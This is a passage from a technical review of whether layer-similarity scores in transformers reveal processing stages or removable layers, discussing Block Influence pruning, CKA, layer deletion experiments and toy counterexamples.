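| Are the states more alike than addition requires? | States, by cosine or CKA | The same for real and artificial states | Sum of separately shuffled updates | Which layers' updates are correlated, and why |
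| Do the layers write similar things? | Updates, by cosine | Record outputs where the model adds them | Updates of different tokens | Size of the updates; similar content in different directions |
| What do the layers share beyond the embeddings? | States minus embeddings, by CKA | Subtract each token's embedding | Running sum of the updates alone | Input content that layers have copied |

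## What high similarity does and does not show about stages and redundant layers

Similarity scores cannot be used to test the assumptions needed to conclude that a bright block in the similarity matrix is a stage of processing, or that a layer can be removed because it barely changes its input.

### From a bright block to a stage

A stage is a run of layers that do one kind of work, while the layers before and after it do another. To infer a stage from a block, a researcher has to assume that:

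- the block is brighter than a running sum would make it, or has an edge that a running sum would not produce;
- it comes from ordinary tokens, because a few extreme tokens can create both a block and its edges;
- layers that leave the state nearly unchanged do similar work.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend. Take a 12-layer stream that starts from zero, with orthogonal updates that all have length 1 except the sixth, which has length 7. Layers 5 and 6 then have a cosine of only 0.30, while layers 6 to 12 all have cosines of about 0.95 or more with one another. The heatmap shows a sharp edge, caused by the one large update, followed by a bright block. Yet each of layers 7 to 12 adds as much new content as each of layers 2 to 5, and those six layers could perform six different functions. Conversely, a real stage in which every layer rewrote most of the state would look dark.

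In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) looked for blocks of similar layers in six transformers that make predictions from tables of data. They computed CKA and average absolute cosine between all pairs of layers on 49 classification tasks. Four of the six models had clear blocks, which they interpret as runs of small, incremental updates. That interpretation stays close to what the scores measure and does not yet cover the kind of work the layers do.

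Some pairs of layers had high cosine similarity but low CKA. Balef and colleagues suggest that this happens because attention heads stretch some coordinates. A large mean shared by all inputs could also cause it, and centering the states before computing the cosine would help distinguish the two explanations.

They also trained simple classifiers on the states of each layer and applied them to other layers. The classifiers transferred better from early layers to later ones than from later layers to early ones. They conclude that each layer adds new features and preserves the old ones, but a running sum would produce the same asymmetry, because a later state contains everything in the earlier one plus whatever the layers between them added.

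Decoders, the part of the model that turns a state into a prediction, can provide better evidence for stages. Balef and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer and found that performance rose abruptly in all six models. A steady accumulation of similar content would not explain this jump, so the layers where it occurred must have added something the prediction depends on.

The researchers also trained a model that applies a single layer repeatedly. It had 20% of the parameters of a six-layer model and performed about as well. One set of weights can therefore replace six layers if it is trained to, but the six original layers may still have done different things. The tabular models were also more sensitive than language models to swapping layers, which is a reason not to treat the layers in a block as interchangeable.

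### Evidence about what the layers do

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes four stages for language models. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the following layers build features of the text. In the second half of the model, many neurons jointly turn these features into a prediction, and the last layers remove what is no longer needed.

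Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without further training, the models still made 72–95% of their original top predictions. Interventions on the first and last layers did the most damage. The revised version of the paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, gives this uneven damage as the motivation for the four stages, which do not come from a matrix of similarities between states.

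Differences in update size could explain part of this pattern. The first layer adds a large update to a state with a small norm, so deleting it changes the inputs to later layers much more than deleting a middle layer does. Lad and colleagues suspect that the first and last layers are sensitive because they change the residual stream so much.

They also applied the model's final classifier to the state after each layer. The intermediate prediction moved little towards the final one in the first half of the model and much faster after that. Growing norms can produce a similar curve. If a 48-layer model's state grows by 4.5% per layer through orthogonal updates, its cosine with the final state is 0.13 at layer 1, 0.35 at layer 24 and 0.59 at layer 36. Almost half of the increase in cosine happens in the last quarter of the model, even though no layer has a special role.

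Two other measurements are more informative. The first is of attention heads, which give more weight to the five preceding tokens in early layers than in later ones. This fits the idea that early layers combine tokens into words. The second classifies neurons by using their weights to determine which next tokens they make more or less likely. "Prediction neurons", which strongly promote a small set of tokens, appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth. In the last layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber prediction neurons. Accumulation cannot have produced this pattern, because the classification doesn't use hidden states.

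Lad and colleagues use cosine similarity only in an appendix. They swapped two layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL and measured how closely the attention and feed-forward outputs of a moved layer matched those of the layer it replaced. The similarity fell sharply about halfway through the model. Unlike residual stream states, these outputs do not contain one another, so the drop is evidence of a change in what the layers write. It does not give precise boundaries between stages, and Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap.

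### Similarity between different inputs

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, measure similarity between the states of different maths problems within the same layer, so the overlap between a token's states in successive layers does not affect their scores.

Qu and Gomes gave the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B 1,200 problems made from 75 templates. Problems from the same template have the same structure but different names and numbers. At each layer, they took the state just before the model gives its answer and computed the cosine similarity between the states for every pair of problems. They placed a boundary wherever the average fell by at least 0.025 from one layer to the next and the drop was also statistically unusual. They then trained classifiers to test what information could be read from the states.

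| Boundary | Where similarity drops | What the classifiers show |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22 | between templates only | accuracy for names and objects in the story falls from 0.78 to 0.53, close to chance |
| Layer 36 | between templates only | no clear change |
| Layer 40 | within templates | accuracy for the numbers in the problem rises from chance to 0.77 |
| Layer 80 | both | accuracy for the final answer reaches 0.93 |

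Accumulation can gradually make different inputs less similar, because each input's specific content builds up around a shared mean. In the earlier toy model, the cosine between different tokens falls by less than 0.025 per layer after layer 10, so steady accumulation would not produce sudden drops at layers 22, 36 and 40. It also does not explain why problems from different templates separate many layers before problems from the same template do.

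The boundary at layer 80 is less convincing. Both curves fall there, but they would also fall if the last layer reduced the mean shared by all problems. The classifier for the answer improves somewhere between layers 40 and 80, which does not place a boundary at layer 80 either.

Qu and Gomes intervened in the model at layer 36, where the classifiers showed nothing. They paired each problem with a version that needs one more operation and gave the model the same worked solution for both. It was complete for the shorter problem but lacked a step for the longer one. They then replaced the last state of the solution in the longer problem with the corresponding state from the shorter one.

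If that state contains information about which steps are still missing, replacing it should make the model stop and answer. The effect was 0.08 at layer 30 and 0.88 at layer 36, where 1 means the model became as ready to answer as it was on the shorter problem. This is good causal evidence that the information reaches that position between those layers, whereas the drop in similarity only suggested which layers to test.

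### From a small change to a removable layer

If layer l is removed, the next layer receives h_(l-1) as its input instead of h_l. Gromov and colleagues argue that if the two states are nearly the same, the next layer's output should also change little. However, cosine similarity does not measure whether later layers amplify the difference or whether the lost content matters for the task, and the removal is harmless only if neither is true.

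Men and colleagues rank layers by Block Influence, one minus the cosine between a layer's input and output, averaged over a set of texts. They then delete the layers with the lowest scores, without retraining. For a small orthogonal update of relative size r, Block Influence is about r²/2, so it mainly measures the size of the update relative to the state. In a running sum of equal-size orthogonal updates, the score would rank layers by depth, consistent with the derivation for random weights.

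The method often preserves multiple-choice scores. Men and colleagues report that removing 10 of Llama-2-13B's 40 layers lowered its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, only from 55.0 to 52.2 (their main table gives 54.7 for the pruned model). The pruned model kept 92% of its average score across 13 benchmarks, but pruning could hardly lower the scores on two of them, CMNLI and WSC, because the full model already scored at chance level.

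Averages also hide large losses. Llama-2-7B kept 86% of its average score after losing 27% of its parameters, but its score for summarizing news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7. In a compressed version of the same model, removing five layers left the MMLU score unchanged at 43.17 but raised perplexity from 8.0 to 11.4.

Gromov and colleagues remove the run of n consecutive layers with the smallest angle between the state entering it and the state leaving it. They then "heal" the model with brief further training. Accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly stable, then dropped to chance once they had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Scores on grade-school maths and on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell as soon as they removed any layers from Llama-2-70B.

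They compared this method with deleting the deepest layers except the last one. Without healing, the simpler method did much worse, so the measured similarity helped to choose layers. After healing, the two methods gave nearly the same results, so success after healing is weak evidence that similarity identified the right layers.

Tests without retraining are more direct. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial; deleting any other single layer barely changed perplexity. Lad and colleagues found that swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one. If neighbouring states are similar, each swapped layer receives almost its usual input and writes almost its usual update, so the sum of their updates changes little. Deletion removes one update entirely. The extra damage from deletion suggests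 that these updates matter, even though the layers tolerate small changes in their inputs.

### A small change that decides the answer

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that the layer with the lowest Block Influence can be indispensable. The simplest version of their construction has three layers and states with three coordinates. The model chooses class A if the first coordinate is larger than the second, and class B otherwise. Every input belongs to class A. With concrete numbers, the states are:

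| Point in the model | State | Block Influence of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | |
| After layer 1 | (0, 1, 10) | 0.90 |
| After layer 2 | (1, 1, 10) | 0.005 |
| After layer 3 | (11, 1, 0) | 0.89 |

Layer 2 adds only 1 to the first coordinate. Layer 3 then adds ten times the value of the first coordinate and removes the 10 from the third. The final state gives the correct class, A. Without layer 2, the first coordinate stays at 0, the final state is (0, 1, 0), and the model is wrong every time.

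This is possible because layer 3 amplifies the small change and layer 1 makes a large change in a coordinate that has no effect on the answer. Increasing the third coordinate and the amplification brings layer 2's Block Influence as close to zero as desired. Hinostroza and colleagues extend the proof to any set of distinct inputs with given labels.

The proof shows that a layer with low Block Influence is not always safe to remove, but it does not show how common the exceptions are in trained models. In this construction, the smaller the layer's change, the more it must be amplified to affect the predictions, which may limit how extreme real cases can be. The third coordinate is less artificial, because trained models also have large components that make up much of the state's length, and some of these barely affect the predictions.

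### How well Block Influence predicts damage

Hinostroza and colleagues then removed individual layers from trained models and compared the change in accuracy with Block Influence, using ten datasets and the 28 middle layers of each model. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A negative correlation is expected, since removing a layer with a higher score should reduce accuracy more. But squared, these correlations mean that the score accounts for only 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in accuracy change.

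These figures exclude the first two and last two layers, which are clearly important. Including them might have raised the correlations but would not have helped with the harder choice among the middle layers.

Layer 16 of OLMo is the clearest case where low Block Influence fails to identify a redundant layer. Its score is very low, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average and reduced performance on ARC-Challenge, a science test, to chance level. Hinostroza and colleagues take this as a sign that later layers amplify the small change it makes. The deletion shows that the layer is important, but it doesn't establish that amplification is the reason.

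They also report that Block Influence gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. That figure makes the ranking look worse than it is, because missing by one place counts as an error and a random order of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time. Their figure for substantial errors, 53.6%, is more useful.

A layer's importance also depends on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of maths problems but by about 1% on a set of programming problems. Block Influence looks much the same across datasets, so it cannot predict such differences.

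Gromov and colleagues found an immediate loss of accuracy on reasoning tasks when they removed layers, but this may come partly from removing the wrong layers. When Hinostroza and colleagues instead chose layers by the measured loss of accuracy, Llama-3-8B kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag after losing 22% of its layers. The comparison isn't exact, because Hinostroza and colleagues used a smaller, newer model and chose layers for the task being tested.

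Similarity still has practical advantages. The next table shows average scores on eight benchmarks after Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B, without healing. The second column gives the scores when they chose layers separately for each task, and the third when they chose one set for all tasks.

| Method for choosing layers | Chosen for each task | Chosen once for all tasks |
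|---|---|---|
| Full model | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Measured loss of accuracy | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Cosine similarity | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Perplexity | 54.9 | 47.1 |

Computing cosine similarity took about 9 minutes on average, while measuring accuracy took 4.6 hours. Cosine similarity was also less sensitive to the choice of data. When Hinostroza and colleagues measured accuracy only on general web text, the model pruned using those measurements scored 50.2, well below the model pruned by cosine similarity. After healing, even removing layers at random gave competitive results at 25% pruning, but at 50% the normalized scores were 42 for measured accuracy, 31 for cosine similarity and 21 for random choice.

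Gahtan and colleagues compared Block Influence with a score based on how much a model's effective depth changes when they leave out one layer. They skipped layers in the order each score suggested and measured perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Layers skipped | Block Influence | Effective-depth score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 662 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 34,625 |
| 8 | 56.1 | 487,295 |

Block Influence is far better here because it measures how much the next layer's input would change if a layer were removed. Effective depth is computed mostly from pairs of layers that are not neighbours. It is also a poor guide to how many layers a model can spare. Llama-3.1-8B has an effective depth of 1.47, but Gahtan and colleagues could skip only one of its 32 layers without raising perplexity by more than 10%. In eight models, the number of layers they could skip was between zero and two.

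Block Influence also works better on some models than on others. *SimDiff* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that pruning with it worked fairly smoothly in Llama-2-7B, but that performance collapsed in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B once a certain number of layers had been removed. The paper proposes adding a measure of the update's absolute size. With a quarter of the layers removed from Llama-2-7B, its best version kept 91% of the average score, compared with 88% for Block Influence.

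That improvement comes entirely from one test, WSC, where the full model scored 37.5 and the pruned one 60.6. On the other nine tests, Block Influence averages higher, 44.0 against 43.0. Absolute size is also not a neutral correction, because it favours keeping late layers when updates grow with depth.

Even an accurate test of deleting each layer on its own would not show which layers can be removed together. If two layers provide the same information, either can be removed, but removing both may greatly reduce accuracy. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer can make another more or less important, so they measure accuracy again after each removal.

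### Why the similarity of states still matters

High similarity between neighbouring states is more than a measurement artefact, because later layers read the accumulated state, and a high cosine means that their input has barely changed direction.

It also makes sense to compare layers coordinate by coordinate. Jiang and colleagues argue that residual connections leave little rotation between layers. In image transformers, they found that the centered cosine between each layer and the last one followed the same trend as CKA. A large rotation should have made the two measures differ.

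The agreement between the two measures supports using cosine within one transformer, but it provides little evidence about whether the layers are redundant. The two measures also follow the same trend in a running sum where every layer adds entirely new content. A rotation confined to a few small components would leave both scores almost unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues applied the final classifier to earlier layers and found that accuracy rose along with similarity to the last layer. They also derived a link between higher similarity and a higher predicted probability, which could explain why a model's top prediction often stays the same from some layer onwards. When it does, the later layers may be unnecessary for choosing the top answer.

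Shared coordinates do not guarantee that a model's final classifier or decoder can use its early states. When Jiang and colleagues trained the final classifier on the states of every layer, early layers became more accurate and more similar to the last one, so standard training had not made full use of them. Balef and colleagues found that separate decoders in the tabular models worked well on early states that the original decoder could not yet use.

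The defence also does not establish how strongly the next layer responds to a small change. Suppose a layer changes the state from (10, 0) to (10, 2), a cosine similarity of 0.98. In the next layer, a neuron with weights (−0.1, 1) that is active only for positive inputs then receives +1 instead of −1. This switches the neuron on, even though the layer that made the change would count as idle under the 95% cut-off.
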